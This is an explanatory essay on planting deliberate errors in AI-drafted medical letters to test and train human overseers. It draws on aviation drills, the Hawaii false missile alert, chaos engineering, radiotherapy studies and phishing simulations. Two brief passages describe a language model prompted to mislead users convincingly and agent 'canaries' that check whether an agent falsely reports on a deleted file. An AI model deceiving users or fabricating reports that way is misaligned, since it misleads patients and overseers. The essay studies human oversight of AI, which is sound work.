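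One weakness is that a busy doctor may write anything just to get to the draft. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI. Asking the doctor for a decision on a random one in five drafts would probably annoy her less than asking every time.

### What unaided work cannot teach

When the clinic switches the AI off, the doctor knows she has to do the work herself. She has no AI draft to check, so she doesn't practise noticing a wrong dose in a fluent, plausible letter. She also doesn't learn which mistakes this particular AI tends to make.

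Manual work did improve the detection of failures in the engine-monitoring experiment, but people in that task caught the automation's failures by watching the same dials they watched when working by hand. For a doctor, by contrast, writing a letter is quite different from checking one that someone else has written.

Skill at a task does not guarantee that people will notice wrong advice about it. The students in the life-support experiments had learned to find faults by hand before they used the aid, yet many still accepted its first wrong diagnosis. More practice by hand might have made them faster, but they needed practice at disbelieving an aid that had been right every time so far. They could only get that from an aid that was sometimes wrong.

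## When a practice failure causes real harm

Deliberately making an aid fail can hurt the people who depend on it. Pilots have died while practising engine failures in real aircraft, and in 2018 a missile drill in Hawaii ended with the state telling the public to take shelter. Yet Netflix has shut down its own working servers at random for years. Whether injecting failures into live work does more good than harm depends largely on how well the failures are contained, and more reliable automation requires better containment.

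### Simulating an engine failure in a real aircraft

Pilots of twin-engine aircraft must show they can keep climbing if one engine fails just after take-off. Without a simulator, an instructor creates the failure in flight by pulling back one engine's power lever. The engine keeps running, so pushing the lever forward should quickly restore its power. Meanwhile, the aircraft is low and slow, and the other engine pushes it to one side, so the trainee loses control if the speed drops too far.

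When an engine fails on a propeller aircraft such as the Embraer Brasilia, an automatic system feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind so that they cause little drag. To imitate this, the instructor pulls the power lever back but leaves just enough power to cancel the propeller's drag. If he pulls the lever back to flight idle, the passing air drives the propeller like a windmill and the drag rises sharply. The trainee then faces two failures at once, one of the engine and one of the feathering system.

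On 22 March 2010, two experienced captains took off from Darwin, in northern Australia, in a Brasilia aircraft with no passengers. One was testing the other. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *Loss of control* (2012), the captain giving the test cut the left engine's power about one second after the aircraft left the ground. He pulled the power lever back to flight idle, contrary to the airline's procedure.

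| Seconds after the power cut | Speed (knots) | Bank to the left | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 0° | Checking captain says "simulated only" |
| 8.5 | 111 | 8° | The other pilot names the failed engine |
| 15.5 | 105 | 15° | Checking captain mentions the heading and says "disengage" |
| 17.5 | 103 | 30° | Stall warning sounds |
| 19.5 | 101 | 46° | Checking captain repeats "disengage" |
| 23.5 | 97 | 168° | Last flight data before impact |

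Both pilots died. The aircraft had left the ground at 113 knots. The manufacturer later found in simulator trials that a pilot could keep control in similar conditions only above about 105 knots, so the exercise began with a margin of about eight knots. The pilot under test held the nose too high, which slowed the aircraft. He also gave the good engine more power than the procedure allowed, which pushed the aircraft harder to one side.

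The investigators estimated that the checking captain had four or five seconds between first seeing the flight exceed its limits and losing control. He could have saved the aircraft only by restoring the left engine's power at once. In one simulator trial, pilots recovered even when they restored power just after the uncontrollable roll had begun. But he seems to have suspected a system that steadies the rudder, and apparently wanted the other pilot to disengage that system.

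In its manual, the airline told check pilots to guard the power levers and be ready to end the exercise. But it had no standard phrase for ending an exercise, and the manual did not require check pilots to stop when the aircraft went outside its limits. The checking captain was also acting as second pilot and assessing the other man's flying while he monitored the flight's safety.

Nobody knows whether he chose flight idle deliberately. Two pilots he had tested earlier said he used it at first, then moved the lever to the correct setting. He may have wanted to see whether the pilot would notice that the propeller had not feathered. If so, he made the test more demanding by giving up much of its safety margin.

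Other crews have failed to restore power in time. The ATSB's *Accident highlights risks inherent in simulated engine failures after take-off* (2020) describes a 2017 crash near Renmark, South Australia, that killed three pilots after a simulated engine failure at about 400 feet. Australian Aviation's *Simulated engine failure behind fatal Angel 44 crash* reports another fatal crash, in which the instructor had very likely cut one engine on a warm, humid day at a high airfield, where the aircraft could not hold its height on the other. A quick way to end an exercise helps little if the person in charge is still working out what is going wrong.

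### Do the drills prevent more accidents than they cause?

Practice causes a noticeable share of the accidents that follow a loss of engine power. The ATSB's *Power loss related accidents involving twin-engine aircraft* (2005) counted 63 such accidents among light Australian aircraft from 1993 to 2002, including nine in which the pilots had planned the power loss as training. *A Review of Training Procedures for Simulated Engine Failure after Take-Off Exercises* (2024) reports that 405 real engine failures or malfunctions from 2008 to 2017 led to nine accidents, two of them fatal. Training and check flights had three accidents in the same period, one of them fatal.

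These figures don't show that a simulated failure is more dangerous than a real one. The three training accidents were among 24 reported occurrences, but exercises that go well aren't reported, and nobody records how many exercises pilots carry out. The ATSB therefore could not determine whether the benefits of practising near the ground outweigh the risks.

A rough calculation suggests that a small benefit would offset the harm. Suppose all three training accidents came from practice near the ground, and without this practice 3% of real engine failures would have ended in accidents instead of 2.2%. The practice would then have prevented about three accidents, as many as it caused. An improvement of that size is plausible. But pilots could also practise higher up or in a simulator, and practice near the ground might add no further benefit.

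Both fatal accidents after real failures occurred at 1,500 feet or higher, while the fatal training accidents for which investigators knew the height happened at or below 400 feet. Instructors may be taking the greatest risks to practise for a situation that isn't typical of real failures. But two accidents are too few to settle this, and seven of the nine accidents after real failures happened during take-off or climb.

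Regulators recommend a minimum height for the exercise of 300 feet in Britain, 400 in the United States and Australia, and 500 in Canada. The 2024 review found no study that compared how pilots perform at different heights. A flight instructor writing in Twin & Turbine (2017) says that pilots cannot practise the most critical engine failure both accurately and safely in an aeroplane.

Simulators remove most of this dilemma. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, had also told the Darwin airline in 2009 that trainees in real aircraft typically got a quarter of the time they would get in a simulator. The airline was about to move its engine-failure exercises to a simulator. Eight days after the crash, CASA approved a Brasilia simulator in Melbourne for such checks. Australian rules had not required the airline to use a simulator, but CASA (2012) then made simulators compulsory, where available,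 for emergency exercises in certain circumstances.

Many smaller aircraft have no suitable simulator, so their pilots still need safeguards when they practise failures in the air. ATSB (2024) describes the changes a flight school made after a loss of control during training. Its instructors now simulate engine failures only with the throttle, and both pilots have to confirm before landing that the engine controls are back to normal. The second rule guards against leaving an injected failure in place after the exercise.

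### Mistaking a drill for reality, and reality for a drill

A drill can also cause harm when someone mistakes it for a real emergency. At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency began an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift by phoning the officers on the day shift. According to MPR News (2018), the script wrongly included the words "This is not a drill". Other workers understood that it was an exercise, but one officer did not, and two minutes later he sent a statewide alert telling people that a ballistic missile was on its way and to take shelter.

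The FCC, the US communications regulator, found in its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* that the Hawaii agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. The FCC was at first unsure whether the officer believed the attack was real. Its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, concluded that he did, because he had not heard or understood the instructions that identified the drill as a test.

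The agency had let a single officer send a missile alert without anyone else's confirmation. It also had no plan for correcting a false alarm, according to Next TV's *FCC*. Requiring a second person's confirmation would probably have stopped the alert, even though the officer had misunderstood the drill. Safeguards should work even when someone mistakes a drill for a real emergency.

The FCC also advised agencies not to say "this is not a drill" during practice, as Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports. The same words had warned Hawaii of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. If drills use them too, people can no longer rely on them to recognize a real emergency.

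In the Darwin crash, the checking captain made the opposite mistake by continuing to treat the flight as an exercise after the stall warning had sounded. The danger was real by then, but it came from a failure he had created himself, and there was no separate event to mark the end of the exercise.

A simulated fault can also mask a real one. Six of the Australian accidents between 1993 and 2002 involved a simulated engine failure that left the aircraft with uneven power, and in two of those the engine did not restart when the pilots reapplied power. In guidance quoted in the ATSB's Darwin report, CASA warns that if an engine really fails while the instructor has it throttled back, the crew may not notice until the aircraft is very hard to control.

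The same confusion could occur in a clinic that plants errors in AI-written drafts. A doctor who knows about the practice might see a letter addressed to the wrong patient, assume it is another test and delete it. If the AI has really begun to mix up patients, nobody else will find out. The clinic could reduce this risk by giving immediate feedback, as threat image projection does, and by asking doctors to report every error, even those they think were planted.

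### Why software companies can break things on purpose

For years, Netflix has run a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down some of the virtual machines, or software-based servers, behind its live service. In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), Netflix engineers write that the company wanted them to design services that would survive the loss of any one machine. They report that all Netflix engineers now do this routinely. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the shutdowns gave engineers an obvious reason to change their designs.

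Netflix experiments on its live service because a test copy cannot easily reproduce the service's size and complexity, according to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018). The engineers hypothesize, for example, that losing a machine will not affect viewers, then shut one down and check whether the number of video streams served per second falls.

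Many of Google's programs depend on an internal service called Chubby, which was so reliable that developers wrote programs that could not cope without it. When Chubby has failed less often than Google promised, Google deliberately takes it offline to expose those programs. *Why Google Crashes their own Service*, a personal blog post, illustrates this with a promise of 99.995% availability, which allows about six and a half minutes of failure in 90 days. If Chubby achieved 99.9999%, it would fail for only about eight seconds, and Google could switch it off for another six minutes without breaking its promise.

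Four features make these failures tolerable, and a simulated engine failure near the ground lacks all of them.

| | Netflix shuts down a machine | Instructor cuts an engine after take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Other machines take over its work | One engine has to do the work of two |
| Scope | One machine among many | The whole aircraft |
| Time to abort | Engineers are at work and ready to respond | Four or five seconds at Darwin |
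| Reversibility | Engineers can start another machine | Nobody can undo a crash |

Netflix runs Chaos Monkey only during working hours so that engineers can respond quickly if something goes wrong. The Hawaii agency held its drill during a change of shift, and a misunderstanding between two supervisors left the drill without enough supervision. Software companies can also tolerate small failures. O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, explains that most services should aim for almost perfect reliability because users can't tell the difference between that and perfect reliability. In medicine, a patient may well feel the effects of a single wrong dose.

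The success of these methods is weak evidence that planted errors would make a doctor read more carefully, because Netflix and Google mainly use them to test machines. When a shutdown exposes a weakness, an engineer can rewrite the program, and the new version will work equally well at any hour. A doctor who misses a planted dosing error may read more carefully afterwards, but her attention can fade again. She may also start to reject good advice because she has been given bad advice, a risk that doesn't arise with servers.

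Designers learned the most from Chaos Monkey. They had time to think and could build the lesson into their programs. A clinic could copy this part of the method without testing its doctors, by entering wrong doses for fictional patients into its own software to see whether the automatic dose checks block those doses.

### How good the containment has to be

If a clinic plants errors in live work, the ones the doctor misses must do less harm than her extra vigilance prevents. Suppose the AI makes an error in a share e of its drafts, and the clinic plants errors in a share i. The doctor catches a share c<sub>0</sub> of errors without injection and c<sub>1</sub> with it. L, for leak, is the chance that a planted error causes harm if she misses it. For simplicity, assume that every natural error she misses causes harm, and that she catches natural and planted errors at the same rate.

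Without injection, the share of drafts that cause harm is

e(1 − c<sub>0</sub>)

With injection, it is

e(1 − c<sub>1</sub>) + i(1 − c<sub>1</sub>)L

Injection reduces harm only if the second amount is smaller than the first, which means that

L < e(c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>) / (i(1 − c<sub>1</sub>))

Suppose, for illustration, that planting errors in 2% of drafts raises the doctor's catch rate from 60% to 70%. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 drafts with a fairly unreliable AI and with a much better one.

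| | AI wrong in 0.5% of drafts | AI wrong in 0.01% of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 500 | 10 |
| Natural errors missed without injection | 200 | 4 |
| Natural errors missed with injection | 150 | 3 |
| Planted errors missed | 600 | 600 |
| L must be below | 8.3% | 0.17% |

The doctor misses 600 planted errors in both cases. Injection has a net benefit with the worse AI as long as fewer than 50 of them cause harm, but with the better AI even one harmful error would cancel the whole benefit. Containment therefore has to be 50 times as strict for an AI that makes a fiftieth as many errors.

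The clinic could relax this requirement by planting fewer errors. If it planted only as many as the AI makes naturally, L would only have to be below one third, however reliable the AI was. But with the better AI, a doctor who reads 10,000 drafts a year would see one planted error a year, which is unlikely to raise her catch rate by ten percentage points. Injection is therefore hardest to justify with very reliable automation, where people get the least natural practice.

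In threat image projection, the fake weapon exists only in the picture, so a screener who misses it does not let a weapon onto an aircraft, and L is close to zero without any further safeguard. A planted dose, however, looks exactly like a real instruction, so some part of the system has to recognise the draft and stop it every time before it reaches the patient.

A clinic can measure L before involving any doctors by having a program approve planted drafts addressed to fictional patients, then checking whether any are sent. To be 95% confident that L is below 0.17%, it would need about 1,800 trials without a leak. This figure holds only if leaks occur independently, but one faulty software update could disable the block and release every planted error that doctors miss that day. The clinic should therefore repeat the test after each update and limit the number of planted errors in use at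 once.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the harm from planted errors that people miss, but the officer in Hawaii caused harm by responding to the drill. A doctor who catches a planted overdose might phone the patient and tell him to stop taking a drug he needs. If A is the chance that catching a planted error leads to harm, the condition becomes

(1 − c<sub>1</sub>)L + c<sub>1</sub>A < e(c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>) / i

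Even if the clinic blocked every planted error the doctor missed, A would have to be below 3.6% with the worse AI and below 0.07% with the better one. The clinic can keep A low by telling the doctor an error was planted as soon as she marks it, before she acts on it.

Errors also differ in severity. If a planted error would do ten times as much harm as a typical natural one, the limit on L is one-tenth as high. The clinic could plant milder errors, but that might train the doctor to spot mistakes that hardly matter.

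False alarms could easily outweigh the benefit. If planted errors made the doctor so suspicious that she replaced a correct letter with a harmful one in one of every 2,000 drafts, she would add 50 harmful letters per 100,000. That would cancel the entire gain with the worse AI, and one such letter per 100,000 would cancel it with the better AI.

Finally, dealing with planted errors takes time. At a rate of 2%, a doctor who reads 10,000 drafts a year would see 200 planted errors. If each took two minutes to deal with, she would spend nearly seven hours a year on them. With the worse AI, this would prevent five harmful errors a year, so she would spend 80 minutes for each one prevented. With the better AI, it would prevent one harmful error every ten years, so she would spend about 67 hours for each one.

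## Planting errors in the output of AI systems

Researchers have proposed tests much like the imaginary clinic's planted wrong doses, and others have found that experts often miss about half of planted errors. Planted errors can help a department estimate how many mistakes get past its staff. But at the rate proposed for live work, one doctor would see too few of them to learn much or be graded fairly.

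### The reliance drill

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call a person over-reliant when she tries to follow AI advice on a problem that she would solve more effectively on her own. In a reliance drill, the organisation tests for this by planting a mistake in the AI's output. She passes if she reports the mistake. If she accepts it, the organisation stops her and flags her as possibly over-reliant.

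Under this definition, someone who accepts a wrong answer is not necessarily over-reliant. Suppose a doctor has never heard of a rare drug interaction and approves a draft that overlooks it. She would have made the same mistake alone, so she needs a pharmacology lesson rather than a warning about AI. The drill cannot distinguish her from an over-reliant doctor, because she never writes her own reply. A clinic could check by asking a few of her colleagues to answer the same message without the draft.

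Hunter and colleagues set out five steps:

1. Decide what mistake to introduce. Where any error would spoil the result, a small one will do. Where speed also matters, investigators have to judge how bad the AI's answer must be before slower human work would beat it. They can also plant mistakes of several sizes and see which ones people miss.
2. Assess the risk. Unannounced drills in ordinary work are the most realistic, but investigators should use a separate training environment if they cannot be sure of stopping a drill before it does harm. For nuclear command and control, the paper rules out live drills altogether.
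3. Run the drill.
4. Look for side effects. Investigators reverse any harm from accepted mistakes and debrief the users. They also watch for staff who become anxious, reject good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors.
5. Correct over-reliance. A warning comes first, then a course on habits such as using checklists. If many people fail, the organisation can add safeguards to the work or, in the extreme, remove the AI.

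The paper's main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the AI is instructed to insert a small amount of wrong medical information. The email system blocks all sending during the drill, and if she tries to send the altered email, she learns of her mistake immediately. She can suspend the drills when a message is urgent. The block would have to stay invisible until she pressed "send", since a greyed-out button would reveal the test.

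Hunter and colleagues propose, but do not report, a randomised trial of reliance drills. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice except for one or two altered answers, each followed by feedback. Questions with altered answers would not count towards anyone's score. Comparing the two AI groups would show whether the drills reduced over-reliance, and whether they lowered overall scores by making students reject good advice. An optional fourth group would see the altered answers without feedback, to separate the effect of the feedback from that of the errors.

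No such trial appears to have been published since. A good result would also be hard to apply to the doctor's emails, because one or two altered answers in 50 to 100 questions is 10 to 40 times the rate of one in a thousand. The students would take the whole test within an hour, so the trial would not show whether any benefit lasted.

The evidence for the feedback is better. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the right answer after each piece of advice from a language model. Within a few rounds, they had adjusted their reliance on the model to match its accuracy. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in ordinary use, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. A drill provides this feedback only about the planted mistake, so the doctor still isn't told about the AI's own errors that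 she approved.

### Canaries

Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar test for people who oversee AI agents. The employer plants known errors, or canaries, in the agent's output, and missing one can trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. The advantage is that the test does not depend on people noticing their own tiredness. The employer could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest canaries for the agent, such as asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it cannot.

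The only evidence cited for canaries aimed at human overseers is two studies of threat image projection at airports. Airports can show each screener hundreds of fake threats a year, so they can score the screener on many trials before acting on the result. An employer who responds to a single missed canary has much less evidence.

Suppose that a doctor misses 40% of planted errors when she is alert and 60% when she is tired, and that she is tired a quarter of the time. One miss raises the chance that she is tired from 25% to only 33%. If every miss triggered a break, two out of three breaks would go to a doctor who was alert. That may be acceptable when the break lasts only ten minutes, but a single miss would be a poor reason to send someone for retraining.

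A miss also does not show whether the doctor was tired, in which case a break might help, or did not know the right dose and needs teaching. The clinic could find out by asking her right away what she had checked and what she remembered, as Manzey's group did when they stopped their control-room simulation after a wrong diagnosis.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. If every planted error is a wrong dose, a doctor can get a perfect score by checking only the dose.

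### How many planted errors reviewers catch

In the experiment closest to the doctor's situation, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the wrong drafts on average. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors submitted 35 to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. A clinic that asked its doctors whether the AI was safe would have learned little about how well they were checking its drafts.

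Bigger errors are easier to catch. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI that rates teaching videos by altering some of its ratings and asking experts whether they agreed with each one. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Given the chance to revise their own ratings, they did so nearly as often where the AI was right (17%) as where it was wrong (21%), so they evidently did not always act on their doubts about a wrong rating.

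The most detailed evidence comes from radiotherapy, where software plans how to aim radiation at a tumour and a medical physicist checks the plan before treatment. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, had a prototype AI system plan treatment for 20 men with prostate cancer. For five of them, the researchers deliberately entered a wrong prescription, a wrong safety margin around the treated area, or both. Five physicists reviewed the plans without being told that the study was about margins. They caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never objected to a correct one. The paper's text and table give different numbers of wrong prescriptions, two or three, both small.

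The physicists did much worse on margins. Two of them never commented on margins, so they missed all four wrong ones. The other three caught all four, but they also objected to 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct ones. Someone who objected to 87% of the plans at random would have a better than even chance of catching all four errors.

The physicists had difficulty because the margins are small and three-dimensional. Some measured them by hand, and one redrew them in other software, which can produce slightly different shapes. In half the plans, the researchers included "standard margin" or "non-standard margin" in the label of the treated area, but this made no difference. The developers are now changing the software to fill in each hospital's usual margins and warn users who alter them. The planted errors were useful because they exposed a check that people could not perform reliably, much as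 Netflix's engineers expose weaknesses by shutting down servers.

Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, inserted radiotherapy plans with simulated errors into real meetings where doctors review one another's plans. The doctors missed 45% of the errors, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*.

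Detection of the planted errors rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four, as more of the doctors became aware of the study. They may have looked harder because they knew about the planted errors, which is what an employer who injects failures would hope for. But only 20 plans contained planted errors, so the rise could easily be due to chance. It also does not show that the doctors caught more real errors.

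A reviewer can also see an error and let it through. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a radiation therapist who named every planted problem aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. In a drill, this would count as a failure to catch the errors, but a course on recognising them would not have helped.

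### Choosing the error

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that success at catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and what she can do about them. A drill score mixes all three. It does not measure a doctor's ability if the planted error was impossible to find or so crude that anyone would catch it.

A clinic could test each planted error before using it by giving it to a few doctors who have plenty of time, access to the chart and a warning that something may be wrong. If they can't find the error, or find it only by also objecting to correct letters, the clinic should discard it and perhaps build an automatic check instead. The wrong margins in the radiotherapy study would fail this test. The clinic could then give the remaining errors to doctors working at their normal pace. The most useful errors are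 those that doctors catch when they read carefully but often miss when they hurry.

Planted errors should also resemble the ones the AI makes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors to evaluate replies drafted by AI. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Planting only wrong doses would leave out some of these problems.

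Omissions may be the most important kind of error to plant. An audit of 50 AI-drafted notes in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invention, a record of procedures that nobody had carried out. Five of the six doctors removed the invention. *For the record* points out that omissions can be harder to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A clinic that planted only false statements could conclude that its doctors were checking well even if they missed most of the AI's errors.

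Planting an omission is easy, since the clinic only has to delete a sentence from a good draft, but choosing the sentence is harder. The six doctors in the audit wrote the same notes by hand, and 58% of the time they also left out the items the AI had omitted, which suggests that many of these items were unimportant. By Hunter and colleagues' definition, a doctor who would have left something out anyway is not over-reliant for failing to add it. The clinic should delete only things that nearly every doctor would have included, such as advice to return if a fever gets worse.

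An AI can also write the errors itself. Hunter and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4o Mini, a small language model from 2024. When asked about a patient's heart sounds, the model normally chose the right diagnosis, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When told to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, it chose a narrowed heart valve and gave a plausible explanation. This method produces errors with little effort, but a drill built this way might be harder than the real task, because the planted errors are meant to persuade, whereas the AI's ordinary mistakes may come with weak reasoning or none.

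Copies of the AI's real mistakes would be more realistic, but they have the opposite bias. The clinic mostly knows about mistakes that someone caught, so a collection of them will contain too many easy ones. The clinic could add mistakes that the first reader missed but that patients reported or a second doctor found by rereading approved letters.

The clinic should also score how doctors respond to good drafts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an experiment in which three of five writing tasks contained planted errors. The researchers recorded how often people accepted faulty work and how often they found fault with sound work. The second measure would have exposed the physicist who objected to almost everything. Anyone who sees errors in three of five tasks will soon grow suspicious, so catch rates may be higher in such an experiment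 than in ordinary work.

### How often one doctor would meet a drill

Suppose a doctor handles 20 AI-drafted messages a day, and the clinic alters one in a thousand, as in Hunter and colleagues' example. She would see an altered message every 50 working days, or about five times a year. If she catches three of the five, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. An airport needed about 100 fakes per screener for a moderately reliable score. At the clinic's rate, the doctor would take 5,000 working days to see that many, which is more than 20 years with normal holidays.

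The wait depends on how she works. Primary care doctors in the United States typically process about 150 inbox messages of all kinds a day, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. If an AI drafted a reply to each one, 100 drills would take nearly three years.

But doctors ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of them. If the doctor with 20 messages a day used the same share and wrote the other replies herself, she would encounter a planted error about once a year. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, where clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. A clinician who rewrites most of a draft may remove the planted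 error without noticing it, so a clinic should not count every altered draft as a test of attention.

Drills this rare are unlikely to train the doctor either. If the AI itself makes a dangerous error in one draft in 400, the drills raise the number of drafts with dangerous errors from 2.5 to 3.5 per thousand, far too little to overcome the prevalence effect. In the life-support experiments, students' trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, whereas the doctor would read about 1,000 drafts between drills. A warning after a missed error might still shock her into reading more carefully for a while, but the effect would have to last ten weeks to reach the next drill.

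If the clinic instead altered one draft in 50, she would get 100 drills in about a year. That might be enough to compare doctors, though not to judge them individually. But planted errors would outnumber the AI's dangerous errors by eight to one, and the clinic would need much stricter containment to meet the break-even condition for harm.

Frequent practice is easier to provide outside live work. AAPM (2024), the American association of medical physicists, describes training for people who check radiotherapy plans and may review several before they find a significant problem. They practise on plans with simulated errors and learn from the ones they miss. A doctor could see as many planted errors in one afternoon of this training as in several years of live drills that plant errors at a rate of one in a thousand. The drills would then be needed only to measure whether the training carried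 over into ordinary work.

### Estimating how many errors get through

Drills are much more informative about a department than about a single doctor. If fifty doctors each receive 20 drafts a day, planting an error in one draft in a thousand gives the department one drill each working day, or about 250 a year. If the doctors catch 70% of the errors, a year of drills gives an estimate of the department's catch rate that is accurate to within about six percentage points. This is useful for what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which an organisation looks at results over time and changes the AI, the task or the staffing.

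The same drills can help to estimate how many of the AI's own errors the doctors miss. Suppose that in a month of 20 working days, the department receives 20,000 drafts and plants 20 errors. The doctors catch 14 of the planted errors, along with 35 that the AI made itself. If they catch both kinds at the same rate, those 35 are 70% of the AI's errors. In general, if S is the number of planted errors, s the number of those caught, and n the number of natural errors caught, the estimated number of natural errors is

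N = n × S / s

In this case, the estimate is 35 × 20/14 = 50 errors, so about 15 got through. The clinic also learns that the AI makes roughly one error in 400 drafts. Software testers call this method error seeding. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

The method is attractive because missed errors are hard to find directly. If a second doctor reread a random 1,000 of the approved drafts, she would find, on average, fewer than one of the 15 errors. Using the 20 planted errors takes far less work, and the clinic already knows where they are.

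Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. If 14 are caught, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the AI could have made 40 to 77 errors of its own, of which 5 to 42 were missed. After a year of similar results, the estimate of the AI's own errors would narrow to about 46 to 55 a month.

The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, and more drills cannot correct it if they aren't. If the doctors catch natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the AI made 100 errors and they missed 65. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. If they had also caught 35 natural errors, the estimated total would have been 64 based on the largest planted errors, or 121 based on the smallest. A clinic should therefore plant several kinds of error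 in roughly the proportions that its AI makes them, and estimate each kind separately once it has enough results.

Planted and natural errors must also be counted in the same way. If the software automatically records that a doctor fixed a planted dosing error, but she has to fill in a form to report a natural one, many natural errors will go uncounted and the estimate will be too low. Someone also has to confirm that the reported errors are real, because overcautious doctors could otherwise make the AI seem much worse than it is.

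If too many errors get through, the department could give its doctors more time per draft or a checklist instead of running more drills. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites earlier studies in which checklists improved error detection in radiotherapy. A second month of planted errors would show whether the change had worked.

### What European law requires

Hunter and colleagues suggest that organisations might adopt drills to get cheaper insurance, reassure customers or comply with the law, citing the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can interpret the output, override or disregard it, and intervene in the system's operation. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article describes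 as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

Article 14 does not require drills or any other test of whether overseers catch errors. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, although general warnings did little for the students in the control-room experiments. Gaube and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To meet that standard, a hospital would need to measure how many errors its staff catch, and it could use drills to do so.

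The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. An assistant that only drafts letters to patients may fall into neither group.

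## What covert tests do to the people tested

There seem to be no long-term studies of people whose employer plants errors in their AI's output. But many employers covertly test their office staff with fake scam emails, and Hunter and colleagues present these tests as a model for reliance drills. In large trials, telling people about their failures usually helped a little, but in the longest trial it seems to have made them easier to fool. The tests also raise questions about deception, stress and discipline that would apply to planted AI errors.

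### How simulated phishing works

The sender of a phishing email poses as someone trustworthy, such as a delivery company or the IT department, to get the reader to open a harmful file or type a password into a fake website. In a simulated attack, the employer or a hired firm sends a harmless imitation, perhaps warning the reader that her account will close unless she logs in. If she clicks the link (and, in some programmes, also enters her password), she learns from a web page that she has failed a test and how she could have spotted the email. Security specialists call this embedded training because the lesson comes during ordinary work, right after the mistake. Someone who ignores the email usually hears nothing.

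### Does the lesson help?

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each employee eight fake emails at random times. Employees fell for an email if they entered a password or enabled macros, small programs that can carry malware, in an attached file. The company randomly chose half the employees to see a lesson when they did this. The lesson pointed out the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, which they could skip. The other half saw no lesson, and nobody told them the email was a test.

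The half who could receive the lesson did worse, falling for 2,730 emails (about 4.6% of those sent), compared with 2,155 (about 3.7%) in the other half. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. One possible reason is that the lesson falsely reassured people. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the lesson page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

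In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues found that training slightly reduced clicking on fake phishing emails among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre. Each employee received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those in four other groups saw one of four lessons. Averaged over the trial's ten emails, the control group clicked nearly 14% of the time and the other groups about 12%. After adjustment for the particular email and other factors, the lessons cut the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 13.7%).

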